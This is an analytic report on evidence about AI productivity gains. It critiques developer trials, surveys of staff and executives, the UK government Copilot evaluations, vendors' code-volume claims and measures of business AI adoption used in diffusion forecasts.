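The raw numbers suggest a speedup, but both intervals for the second trial also include no effect and a slowdown. *METR's developer productivity research* (Bowley, 2026) corrects posts that announced an "18% productivity boost". The 18% is a reduction in time for ten people, and METR considers it unreliable.

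METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger, because of selection bias. More developers than before refused to take part because they would have had to do half of their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. One developer didn't complete any of the tasks on which AI was forbidden.

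Suppose, for example, that a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours by hand, and AI halves the time for five of them and does nothing for the others. The true saving is five hours out of 20, or 25%. If the developer holds back four of the five tasks that AI speeds up, the experiment covers six tasks that take 12 hours by hand, and the measured saving is one hour, or 8%.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably drove some people away. Developers who set an agent to work often switched to an unrelated task while they waited, which made it hard to measure how long either task took. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it called its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. The people it lost were those who used AI most heavily, whom a forecaster would most want to know about. But they and the missing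 tasks seem to be a minority, which limits the bias.

Developers' refusal suggests that they value the tools, but the first trial showed that people can like a tool that slows them down.

### What has changed in the tools

Giving everyone the same task is one way to avoid this selection. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (November 30, 2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of active working time to make a program run faster. Each was randomly assigned one of two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speedup of 1.8 times. The pilot had no group without AI, so the speedup measures the difference between the two models, not the total benefit of either. One task in one kind of research is also weak evidence about ordinary office work.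 Still, the 45% cut in working time from changing models is larger than the gains in the earlier trials from having any AI at all.

Those earlier trials tested tools that most companies have since replaced or improved:

| Study | What people used | When |
|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Suggested chat replies from GPT-3 | From fall 2020 |
| Cui and colleagues | GitHub Copilot as an autocomplete | September 2022 to December 2023 |
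| Dillon and colleagues | Microsoft 365 Copilot for email, meetings and documents | September 2023 to October 2024 |
| METR, first trial | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | February to June 2025 |
| METR, second trial | The latest tools, increasingly agents such as Claude Code and Codex | From August 2025 |

*Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) calls autocomplete and chat the first generation of tools and notes that productivity research had hardly looked beyond them. METR's first trial is a partial exception, because Cursor's agent could edit files and run commands. With second-generation tools, a developer describes a whole task and the agent works through it. Microsoft, where Cui and colleagues studied autocomplete, rolled out two such agents in early 2026, according to *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (2026).

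On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs in open-source software, the best AI systems solved 2% of problems in October 2023 and 78% in April 2026, according to *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* (2026). The models in METR's first trial scored 49% and 62% on the same test. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the newest models are getting harder to measure. The 15%, the 26% and the 19% slowdown are therefore sound findings for the tools tested, but they poorly predict the effects of current ones.

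### From a faster task to the accounts

Even a large speedup on one task can barely move a company's results. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer, explained the reason in 1967 for machines. If AI helps with a share *p* of the work and makes that part *s* times as fast, the time for the whole job, as a fraction of the original, is:

time = (1 − *p*) + *p* / *s*

Suppose writing code takes 30% of the time needed to release a new feature, and the rest goes to deciding what to build, reviewing, testing and meetings. If AI doubles the speed of coding, the feature takes 0.7 + 0.15, or 85% of the original time. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the feature still takes 73%, and even instant coding would only cut that to 70%.

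In Microsoft's trial, email took up 29% of a 40-hour week, so a 31% cut in email time for regular users saved 9% of the week. For everyone with a licence, the saving was 3%, about the same as the average Humlum and Vestergaard estimated for Danish chatbot users.

AI may also make slow steps, such as code review, even slower. Suppose a team submits 100 pull requests a week, its reviewers can handle 110, and AI raises submissions by 26%. Finished work rises by only 10%, and 16 unreviewed requests pile up every week. Something like this seems to have happened at many companies. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, describes records from 22,000 developers on 4,000 teams, collected by the software company Faros AI. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several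 times faster than their output. The records have no randomly chosen comparison group, so other changes at these companies may be partly responsible.

The amount of code produced is an especially misleading measure of productivity. Anthropic reported that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as before AI. In METR's *Notes*, Thomas Kwa argues that, under standard economic assumptions, this implies individual researchers became more than twice as productive. That would be a very large gain, but far less than eightfold.

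People will need to spend time checking AI output as long as its quality is uneven. METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written code changes that had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) tested six current models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

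Trials also tend to leave out the cost of running the tool. An autocomplete licence has a fixed monthly price, but agents often charge by the token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes. *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the price of Claude Fable 5.2 as $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. At those prices, a developer's agents would cost $50 a day if they read five million tokens and wrote 250,000, or $11,000 over 220 working days.

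These effects multiply. Suppose a company pays 100 developers $150,000 each, or $15 million in total. The 60% adoption rate below is close to what Cui and colleagues saw, and 50% is Forrester's standard value for the share of freed time that becomes useful work. The other shares are invented.

| Step | Share of all developers' time | Value a year |
|---|---|---|
| AI doubles the speed of coding, 30% of the work | 15% | $2.25 million |
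| Extra checking takes 5% of users' time | 10% | $1.5 million |
| 60% of developers use the tool | 6% | $900,000 |
| Half of the freed time becomes useful work | 3% | $450,000 |

A tool that doubles the speed of coding thus adds 3% to useful output. If each of the 60 users consumes $50 of tokens a day, the company pays $660,000 a year and the return is minus 32%. At $15 a day, it pays $198,000 and the return is 127%. These costs exclude training and support.

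If a better tool made coding ten times as fast instead of twice as fast, the annual benefit would be $990,000 and the return at $50 a day would be 50%. If it still only doubled speed but also helped with testing, review and planning, so that it covered 70% of the work, the benefit would be $1.35 million and the return 105%.

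## How far deployers' own reports can be trusted

Few deployers run controlled trials. Most ask staff how much time a tool saves, or ask managers what it has done for the business, and report the answers. The best test of such answers is METR's first trial, in which developers believed AI had cut their working time by 20% when it had increased it by 19%. METR knows of no other study that compares survey answers with a field experiment for the same people and measure. Other, weaker checks compare a reported gain with another answer from the same person, with usage logs, with colleagues who lack the tool, or with what happened a year later.

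### Two answers from the same executive

Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce*, report on 734 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, who answered a survey near the end of 2025. The researchers asked about productivity in two ways. Executives estimated directly how much AI had changed output per worker. They also estimated how much AI had changed revenue and how much it had changed employment, which gives an implied figure:

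implied gain = change in revenue − change in employment

If AI raises a company's revenue by 2% and shrinks its workforce by 0.5%, the implied gain in revenue per employee is 2.5%. The table shows the average changes that executives credited to AI. Large firms are those with at least 500 employees.

| | Output per worker, as reported | Revenue | Employment | Implied gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small firms, 2025 | +1.67% | +0.54% | −0.01% | 0.55% |
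| Large firms, 2025 | +2.10% | +1.04% | −0.01% | 1.05% |
| Small firms, expected in 2026 | +2.97% | +1.82% | +0.08% | 1.74% |
| Large firms, expected in 2026 | +3.06% | +1.83% | −0.70% | 2.53% |

Across all firms, the average implied gain was 0.6% for 2025 and 1.8% for 2026. In 2025 the reported gain was about three times the implied gain at small firms and twice at large ones.

Baslandze and colleagues think the gap probably comes from revenue lagging behind, as in the productivity J-curve. As support, they point out that the gain executives reported for 2025 is close to the implied gain for 2026 in every sector studied.

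This support is weaker than it looks, because the revenue and employment changes are also the executives' own estimates. Nobody checked them against accounts, so the comparison shows that the executives' answers are inconsistent, but not which answer is right. The implied gain for 2026 is a forecast by the same executives in the same survey. Optimism about next year would produce the same pattern as a real coming rise in sales. Asking these executives again about 2026 would help separate the two explanations.

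The gap may have other causes. A team that can produce 2% more may have no customers for the extra work, and so earn no extra revenue. The answer categories could also exaggerate small differences. The researchers counted "1 to 5%" as 3% and "little to no change" as zero, so a firm with true gains of 1.2% in output and 0.8% in revenue could show a gap of three points instead of 0.4. However, they found much the same results when they converted the answers in other ways.

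Whether AI appears profitable can depend on which of the two answers is used. The median small firm in the survey expected to spend $357 per employee on AI in 2026. If such a firm has sales of $200,000 per employee and keeps 10% of any extra sales as profit, the implied gain of 1.74% would add $348 of profit per employee, a return of minus 3%. The reported gain of 2.97% would add $594, a return of 66%.

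Both answers may still be too high. Executives on the central banks' panels were asked about three years instead of one, and they put the average gain in sales per employee at 0.29%.

### Time saved and work produced

In *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, Suh and Oh (2026) tested whether saved time becomes extra output, using a Bank of Korea-funded survey of 5,512 Korean workers in May and June 2025. Workers chose their main tasks from a list and estimated how AI had changed the weekly hours they spent on each. They also estimated their output relative to a pre-AI level of 100.

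Among people who had used AI in the previous week, working time fell by an average of 3.8%. About half had saved almost no time, and 36% said their output had fallen. The correlation between time saved and change in output was 0.008, so workers who saved more time did not tend to report larger increases in output.

Suh and Oh also estimated how much output rose for each 1% of time saved. Their estimate was 0.00%, with a 95% range of about −0.32% to +0.32% based on the published standard error. If all the saved time had gone into more of the same work, the figure would be about 1%. Forrester's standard assumption that half of saved time becomes productive implies about 0.5%, which is also outside the range.

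That isn't conclusive, because errors in the answers would hide a real relationship. If half of the variation in reported time savings is guesswork, the true effect could be twice the estimate, which would put the upper end of the range at 0.64%. The questions would also miss some benefits. A worker who saves an hour on reports and spends it training a colleague would show a time saving but no extra reports.

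Suh and Oh conclude that workers take most of the gain as leisure on the job. But in the Danish survey of chatbot users, most said they spent the saved time on other tasks, and few said they took more breaks. Some may not have wanted to admit to taking more breaks. Suh and Oh avoided that problem by inferring leisure from hours and output, but their method depends on people estimating both correctly.

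Reported time savings overstate what an employer gets back, but not necessarily what workers gain, because an easier day is a benefit to them that business cases leave out.

### Twenty-six minutes a day

The best-known figure for time saved by office AI comes from the British civil service. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff at 12 organizations tried Copilot from October to December 2024 and saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 working days a year. A minister told Parliament that the trial had used "a robust methodology", according to UK Parliament's *AI in Government* (2025). Microsoft has repeated the figure on its website, describing it as time that civil servants no longer spend on administration.

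The figure comes from one survey question. Near the end of the trial, users picked a range for the time they saved on an average day, from less than five minutes to more than an hour. The analysts replaced each range with its midpoint, counted the top range as 60 minutes, and took the average. They had no comparison group, and the Government Digital Service itself advised readers to consider such savings alongside research on their actual value.

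Only 7,115 people, 36% of licence holders, answered the survey, and they seem to have been more active users than the rest. Just 2% of them had never used the tool, while about 20% of all licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days, according to usage data. If those inactive people saved nothing and the survey is right about everyone else, the average saving per licence falls from 26 minutes to about 21.

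### What staff wrote in their diaries

The Department for Business and Trade, one of the 12 organizations, also ran its own evaluation with 1,000 licences. Its report, *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025), is based mainly on diaries that staff kept for a week. For each use of Copilot, they wrote down how long the task took and how long they thought it would have taken without the tool. Three hundred people returned usable diaries, which covered 1,424 uses.

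The analysts then made two corrections that the cross-government survey did not. They counted the time spent on a task as a loss if the person hadn't used Copilot's output, or had done the task only because they had Copilot. For example, if someone spends half an hour on a set of illustrations and estimates that the job would have taken two hours by hand, the diary shows a saving of an hour and a half. If nobody would have made the illustrations without Copilot, the corrected figure is a loss of half an hour.

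| Task | Average hours saved, as recorded | After both corrections |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting documents | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| Transcribing or summarizing meetings | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Data analysis | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Brainstorming | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Editing documents | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Presentations | 0.8 | 0 |
| Generating images | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The average saving for each task, multiplied by the number of times staff recorded it, comes to about 56 minutes a day per diary before the corrections and about 24 minutes after them. More than half the recorded saving therefore came from work that staff threw away or would not otherwise have done. The corrections may be slightly harsh, since a task someone does only because of Copilot can still be useful.

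The corrected figure is close to the 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, but the people who kept diaries were probably not typical. About 82% of them had volunteered for the pilot, compared with about 70% of all licence holders. In Microsoft's usage data for the department, the average licence holder took 72 Copilot actions in 63 working days, or 1.14 a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes for the daily saving to reach 26 minutes.

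The diaries record nearly one task per person per working day, and many tasks need several actions. If a task takes two actions on average, which is a guess, the typical licence holder did about 0.57 tasks a day. At the diaries' corrected average saving of 26 minutes per task, that saves 15 minutes a day, or about 1.25 hours a week. The saving across all licence holders in Microsoft's randomized trial was similar, at 1.3 hours a week.

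### Watching people do the work

The Department for Business and Trade watched six Copilot users and five colleagues who didn't have it do short exercises. An analyst who didn't know who had used Copilot marked the results out of five.

| Exercise | Time with Copilot | Time without | Accuracy with Copilot | Accuracy without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarizing reports | 12:37 | 41:34 | 4 | 2.5 |
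| Writing emails | 7:30 | 7:43 | 4.3 | 4 |
| Making slides | 10:47 | 18:30 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Analysing data in Excel | 25:01 | 20:33 | 1.5 | 2.7 |

The results for summaries and emails agree with the diaries, but the Excel result contradicts them. Diary writers thought Copilot saved them more than half an hour on data analysis, even after the corrections, while people in the exercise were slower with it and made more mistakes. They made slides faster with Copilot, but the slides were much worse. With so few participants, one skilled Excel user could have produced the difference in the Excel results, so the exercise is mainly useful for identifying claims that deployers should test properly.

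The department found no robust evidence that the time savings had raised productivity, though measuring productivity wasn't a main aim and it collected little data on it. Colleagues without licences hadn't noticed any improvement in those who had them.

### Asking the people without the tool

The Department for Work and Pensions' *An Evaluation of DWP’s Microsoft 365 Copilot Trial* (2026) went further than the other two evaluations by surveying 2,535 staff without licences as well as 1,716 Copilot users. Of the users, 30% said Copilot saved them more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes, and 27% said less than 30. Averaged in the same way as those in the cross-government survey, these answers come to about 37 minutes a day.

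The analysts then compared how long users and non-users said they spent on eight routine tasks, such as writing emails and searching for information. Users reported spending 10 minutes less. After the analysts adjusted for grade, age, type of job, interest in AI and other differences, the gap was 19 minutes, which the department reports as the daily saving.

The 19 minutes is an average saving across eight tasks, not the total saving per person. The analysts defined it that way, and the savings for the individual tasks, which range from 9 to 26 minutes, do average 19. Added together, they come to 155 minutes a day, more than a third of a 7.4-hour working day, which is hard to believe when only 30% of users claimed to save even one hour. Users may do only a few of the tasks on a given day, or they may be bad at estimating how long routine work takes. The 19 minutes can't be compared with the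 26 minutes in the cross-government survey, because they measure different things.

The adjusted result is also sensitive to which factors are included. Adding grade, age, job and health to the calculation barely changed the 10-minute saving, but adding people's interest in AI raised it from 11 minutes to 19. The department argues that people who are keen on AI tend to spend longer on these tasks, which hides part of the saving. But it asked about their interest after they had used Copilot, and using it may have made them keener, as the department acknowledges.

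The Department for Work and Pensions didn't allocate licences at random, and it had no record of how long tasks took before the trial. It also notes that people who wanted to keep their licences may have given favourable answers, and 77% of users were extremely interested in having theirs extended. The comparison group is an improvement, but it can't correct for exaggeration because both groups estimated their own time.

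### Faster work and more valuable work

In a survey published in May 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers separately about AI's effect on the speed and the value of their work. Respondents included 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. The median respondent said that AI made them three times as fast, but the median answers for how much more valuable their work had become were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. One version asked how long equally valuable work would have taken them without AI, and another asked how many copies of themselves without AI their team would need to hire.

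The answers differ partly because AI changes what people choose to do. Suppose a researcher spends 10% of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand, and AI makes no difference to the other 90%. The speed gain for the week is:

(0.9 × 1) + (0.1 × 30) = 3.9 times

The researcher would never have spent three weeks building the website by hand, because it isn't worth that much time, so counting those weeks as time saved would overstate the benefit. The Department for Business and Trade corrected for the same problem in tasks that staff did only because they had Copilot.

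METR gives several reasons to doubt even the lower figures:

- METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group. METR thinks the likeliest reason is that they know about the gap between belief and measurement in its first trial.
- Seven people gave an answer of ten times or more to at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. It thought one of the other five really did have AI agents doing an impressive amount of work, though probably work that was faster or more plentiful, not more valuable.
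- Two of the value questions should have produced matching answers and didn't.
- Only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part, so respondents may have had unusually strong views on AI.

The respondents also estimated that in March 2025, AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable as it would have been without it. Developers in METR's first trial had expected about the same gain at that time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey respondents may have done different work and really gained, but recalling a gain a year later doesn't make the estimate more accurate. METR still thinks the survey averages could be right. It recommends that AI companies ask about value instead of speed, and prioritize surveying managers or productivity researchers over the staff who do the work.

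### Expected job cuts

Forecasts are easier to check than perceived gains because they can be compared with outcomes once the year is over. In McKinsey's surveys, 32% of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce, but only 14% later said that it had. To check whether this was because different people had answered, Tinkoff and colleagues looked at the 552 respondents who took both surveys and found the same pattern.

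Executives overestimated how much AI would both increase and reduce their workforces. In 2025, 13% expected AI to increase their workforce, and a year later 8% said that it had. Two-thirds reported little or no change, compared with the 43% who had expected that. The forecasts of job cuts were further off than those of increases, but a bias toward predicting cuts does not explain the whole error.

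A business case that relies on smaller payrolls inherits this error. If a company plans to cut ten jobs at $60,000 each to pay for a system that costs $400,000 a year, it expects a return of 50%. If it cuts only four, it saves $240,000 and the return is minus 40%. Four in ten is slightly below the 44% of forecasts that came true in McKinsey's survey, but the survey counts organizations, not jobs, so it can't show how large the shortfall in a typical plan would be. Respondents were no more cautious in 2026, when 39% of them expected AI to reduce employment in the coming year.

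### Reasons to claim too much

*Regulating AI Deception in Financial Markets* (Velikodny, 2026) argues that competition pushes firms to overstate their technological sophistication. In March 2024, the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged two investment advisers, Delphia of Toronto and Global Predictions of San Francisco, with "AI washing", or making false claims about using AI (Fortune, 2024). The firms had told clients that they used AI in ways that they did not, and they settled for a total of $400,000 in penalties (Carrier Management, 2024).

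The SEC has continued to bring such cases, and Corporate Compliance Insights describes similar actions by the US Justice Department. *The First Real Test*, a client note from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, explains that the SEC is applying the ordinary law on misleading investors and has not needed new rules. EconoTimes' *SEC Enforcement Chief Says AI Disclosures Could Trigger Action* (2026) reports that David Woodcock, the SEC's head of enforcement, told Reuters in October 2026 that the agency was examining what AI companies disclose to investors.

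These enforcement cases do little to deter false claims about returns. Investigators can establish whether a company had the AI it advertised, but they have a much harder time proving that a claimed 20% productivity gain is false when the company never defined productivity and its staff sincerely believe the number. Enforcement therefore probably makes it riskier to invent an AI system than to exaggerate what a real one achieves.

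A company that cuts staff because sales are weak may prefer to attribute the cuts to AI, since that suggests lower costs in future. The chief financial officers in the survey described earlier had less reason to impress anyone, because the researchers publish only anonymized answers. They attributed an average 0.01% fall in employment to AI in 2025, at large and small firms alike. Some large layoffs may still be due to AI, but they would be exceptions. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's reversal over 45 jobs shows that checking the workload can undermine a company's claim that AI made jobs unnecessary.

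Companies that both sell and use AI have the strongest motive to report favorable results. Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published these figures, which also help advertise its product.

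A securities filing is a better source than a customer story because the law punishes false statements in it. Its numbers are probably accurate, but they measure activity. If the value of an engineer's work doubled, the top of the range in METR's survey, while the amount of code grew 45-fold, the average line would be worth about 4% of what it was before. Anthropic's engineers may have gained far more than METR's respondents, who had older models and mostly worked elsewhere, but code volume alone can't show how much more. A company could also gain a lot without writing more code, if AI helped it find simpler designs.

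Staff surveys are closer to what an investor wants to know, but Anthropic's have been small. METR notes that the surveys published with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 had fewer than 20 participants each, and that the one for Claude Mythos was a poll of 130 people on the company's internal messaging system.

### Reasons to report too little

Managers can't report gains from tools they don't know about. In the NANDA study, staff used personal AI tools at nearly every company. If those tools help, the company's revenue may rise, but an executive filling in a survey would credit something else. Unapproved use also distorts comparisons between companies, because some companies counted as non-users have staff who use the tools.

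Staff have their own reasons not to tell managers that AI saves them time. If Suh and Oh are right that people take the saved time as leisure, they would lose that leisure by reporting it. Even approved use of AI may go unrecorded. The Department for Business and Trade has a disclaimer for staff to add to work that AI helped with, but nobody mentioned it in interviews and only some of the Copilot users in the observed exercises added it.

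Some benefits don't appear in revenue or in minutes saved. Neurodivergent staff at the department were significantly more satisfied with Copilot than other users were. One person with a hearing disability said that meetings had become less tiring because Copilot kept a record of them. At the Department for Work and Pensions, licence holders rated the quality of their work about half a point higher on a seven-point scale than non-users did, and the gap in job satisfaction was slightly larger. These are opinions, and the same enthusiasm could inflate them. But a pensions office has no sales, so sales figures can't show whether its letters have improved.

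Secrecy is harder to measure, and no study described here shows how often firms hide their gains from AI. A firm that has found a profitable use for AI may not want to teach its competitors, and one that bills by the hour may not want clients to know that the work now takes half as long. The SEC's enforcement staff are also looking for companies that fail to disclose their use of AI properly, according to Law360's *The SEC Is Reading Your Corporate AI Disclosures*, so officials may eventually uncover more of this secrecy. Most of the firms that Flyvbjerg's team asked for project records refused, and these may have included firms with good results as well as firms with bad ones.

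The reasons for under-reporting mostly affect what executives say about their whole company. They give much less reason to trust a figure such as 26 minutes a day, which comes from people who know they are using the tool and have been asked how much it helps. Nearly all the available checks on such self-reports suggest that the true gain is smaller.

### What makes a self-report more credible

The following features are in rough order of importance, judging by how much difference each one makes in the evidence above.

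1. **Someone has measured the same work in another way.** Timing the tasks in METR's first trial turned a believed saving into a loss, and watching civil servants use Excel raised doubts about what colleagues had written in their diaries.
2. **The question is about results.** METR's respondents claimed to be three times as fast but at most twice as valuable, and Korean workers who saved more time did not report more output. A figure for lines of code, documents or prompts is further still from a return.
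3. **The figure leaves out work that nobody needed.** The Department for Business and Trade removed more than half of its recorded savings by correcting for unused output and for tasks that staff would not otherwise have done.
4. **The gain has already happened.** Fewer than half as many organizations cut jobs because of AI as had expected to, and the lag that might explain the chief financial officers' answers depends on their forecasts for 2026.
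5. **People without the tool answered the same questions.** Users at the Department for Work and Pensions claimed about 37 minutes a day when asked directly, but the comparison with non-users gave a different figure that depended heavily on one adjustment. A comparison group helps most when staff receive licences at random and someone records their working time beforehand.
6. **The report covers people who stopped using the tool or never started.** In the cross-government trial, this alone could lower the saving from 26 minutes to 21.
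7. **The person reporting has little to gain from a high number, or something to lose from a false one.** Anonymous answers to researchers and statements in a securities filing are better than a customer story on a vendor's website. This comes last because honest people made most of the errors described here.

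## What the record implies for forecasts of AI diffusion

Diffusion is the spread of a technology across firms and, within each firm, across its work. Forecasts of AI's effect on output and jobs depend on how fast both happen. The record of enterprise automation can inform these forecasts. A high failure rate among projects doesn't by itself mean that a technology will spread slowly, though people often infer that it does.

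### Three ways to forecast

One method extends a curve. Few firms use a new technology at first, then many join within a few years, and finally only the holdouts remain. Plotted over time, the share of users makes an S shape, which forecasters often describe with the logistic formula:

share of firms at time *t* = *K* / (1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *m*)))

Here *K* is the ceiling, the share that will ever use the technology. *r* is the speed of adoption, and *m* is the date when adoption reaches half the ceiling.

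Every two weeks, the US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they have used AI in the previous two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultant's running table of the results, shows that 17.3% said yes in mid-November 2025 and 24.6% in early October 2026. A forecaster who fits a logistic curve to those two points still has to choose a ceiling for adoption.

| Assumed ceiling | October 2027 | October 2028 | October 2031 |
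|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of firms | 35% | 47% | 80% |
| 40% of firms | 31% | 36% | 40% |

Both curves fit the two surveys exactly. They differ by less than four points after a year but by about 40 points after five, so early adoption data are useful for forecasting the next year but unreliable for the long run.

Task-based models work from the other end, by adding up the work that AI could do. The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used one in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, with this equation:

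productivity gain = share of the economy's tasks that AI takes on × average cost saving on those tasks

Acemoglu assumed that AI could affect about 20% of tasks by value, and that using it would be profitable for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of the economy. Two early experiments suggested an average saving of 27% in labour costs. Wages are a little over half of total costs, so the overall saving is about 14.4%. Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives 0.66%, which Yotzov and colleagues cite as Acemoglu's upper limit for the ten-year rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined).

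Yotzov and colleagues compare this with an estimate by Briggs and Kodnani, economists at Goldman Sachs, that generative AI could raise labour productivity by 1.5 percentage points a year for ten years. That compounds to 16%, about 24 times Acemoglu's figure. Part of the gap exists because Acemoglu estimates total factor productivity, which, unlike labour productivity, doesn't rise when firms simply buy more equipment. Most of it comes from different assumptions about how many tasks AI will take on and how much it will save on each. Misch and colleagues applied Acemoglu's framework to Europe and estimated a gain of 1.1% over five years, a yearly rate more than three times his.

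The task lists behind such models only partly predict who uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared actual use with several published scores of how exposed each job is to AI. Depending on the score, they explained 5% to 53% of the differences in use between occupations. Clerical and administrative workers stood out for using AI less than their jobs' scores predicted, possibly because they have modest technology skills. Enterprise automation mostly targets clerical work, so a forecast that relies on exposure scores may be too high in the area where companies have been promised the most.

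The third method is to ask firms what they plan to do. The Census Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and the US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) has compared their answers with what happened. On average, expected use was within two percentage points of actual use, according to BEA's *Evaluating Predictions of AI Use and Actual Use*, though accuracy varied greatly between industries.

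A forecast error of two percentage points is large when very few businesses use the technology. In the third quarter of 2023, businesses expected the share using AI to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed's report on the same research. Highfill and Samuels's *AI Expectations and Outcomes* describes a learning curve, with adoption at first slower than firms expected, then faster, and lately close to their forecasts. In late 2025, just over 20% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21% were. A forecast of no change would have been off by about three points, so the expectations had some predictive value.

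Firms have been much worse at predicting what AI will do for them. McKinsey's respondents expected more than twice as many workforce cuts as they later reported. Highfill and Samuels compared the reasons early adopters gave in 2019 for using AI, such as automating labour, with later figures for their industries. Some of the changes the adopters hoped for occurred, but often there was no clear link between their reasons and the later figures.

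### Why adoption figures disagree

Yotzov and colleagues note that published estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. Some of the gap arises because the estimates cover different years. The lowest figures they list are 3% of US firms in 2019 and 5% in early 2024, while McKinsey's 88% is for 2025. But estimates for the same few weeks also differ widely. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, compares three American surveys from the end of 2025. The table adds McKinsey's survey and two other readings of the Census data.

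| What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|
| Firms that used AI to produce goods or services (Census, old question) | About 10% |
| Firms that used AI in any business function (Census, new question) | 18% |
| The same, weighted by number of employees | 32% |
| Workers who use generative AI at work (Real-Time Population Survey) | 41% |
| Employees whose firm uses AI (Atlanta Fed executive survey) | 78% |
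| Respondents whose organization regularly uses AI in at least one function (McKinsey) | 88% |

The first two rows come from one survey a few weeks apart. According to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026), adoption under the old wording rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% by late 2025. In November 2025 the Census Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" in the question with "any of its business functions", and the figure rose to about 18%. A manufacturer that used a chatbot for marketing but not in the factory could now say yes. The rate for manufacturers rose by 7.5 percentage points, or 159%.

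The national AI adoption rate depends on whether it is weighted by firms or by employees, because a small share of firms employs most workers. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of US firms and 56% of employment, according to Allen. By October 2026, 40.7% of them used AI. They add 0.4 points to the national rate when it is weighted by firms (0.9% × 40.7%) and 23 points when it is weighted by employees (56% × 40.7%).

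Allen seems to go too far in attributing most of the disagreement between the surveys to such differences in who is counted. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) used the Census survey itself and puts the share weighted by employment at 32%. Weighting therefore accounts for 14 of the 60 points between the Census's 18% and the Atlanta Fed's 78%. The other 46 points must come from differences in the questions, the samples or the people answering. Allen suggests that Census respondents may take the question to mean substantial use, while senior executives may feel pressure to say that their company uses AI.

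The Census survey has its own weaknesses. About 10% of the businesses contacted responded during the period Bonney and colleagues studied, though that was still some 117,000 businesses. Of those that responded, 10% or 11% said they did not know whether their firm used AI. Excluding them would have raised the 18% figure to about 20%.

Payment records don't depend on what people remember. According to FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), more than half of all businesses paid for an AI product in September 2026. The data come from Ramp, which handles companies' spending, and the exact figure, 55.9%, is a share of Ramp's own customers (Benaich, *AI adoption in 2026*, 2026). It therefore doesn't represent all businesses, and firms that choose a newer payment service may also be quicker to buy AI. The figure also misses firms that use only free tools and includes firms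 that pay for licences nobody uses.

The latest Census figure in Kent Applied's table is 25.0%, for October 19 to November 1, 2026. An executive order had just led the Census Bureau to change its question again, this time to ask businesses whether they used "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this was formerly called AI (Willison, 2026, *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*). The first result under the new wording was 24.2%, down from 24.6% just before, so the change seems to have confused few respondents.

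Short-term movements can also mislead. In September 2025, a chart by the investment firm Apollo appeared to show AI use falling among large companies, from about 14% to 12%. Willison redrew the chart a year later, and under the broader question, use among firms with at least 250 employees rose from about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

### Having a tool and using it for much of the work

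Every figure so far counts a firm or worker as a user after very little use. An accountant who asks a chatbot to reword one email a week counts the same as one whose software agents process every invoice.

Allen's note gives a better idea of how much people use AI. In November 2025, 41% of American workers used generative AI in their jobs, but only 12% had used it every day in the previous week. Among the executives the Atlanta Fed surveyed, 35% used AI for up to an hour a week and 29% for between one and five hours.

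Use inside firms is narrow as well. Bonney and colleagues found that 57% of firms using AI had it in three or fewer business functions, with sales and marketing the most common and distribution and production among the least. Two-thirds used it only to help staff with tasks they already did. Of the firms that had replaced any tasks, 71% had replaced only a small number. Tabarrok reports that in the same survey 95.7% of businesses said AI had not changed their total employment in the previous six months, and the rest split almost evenly between increases and decreases.

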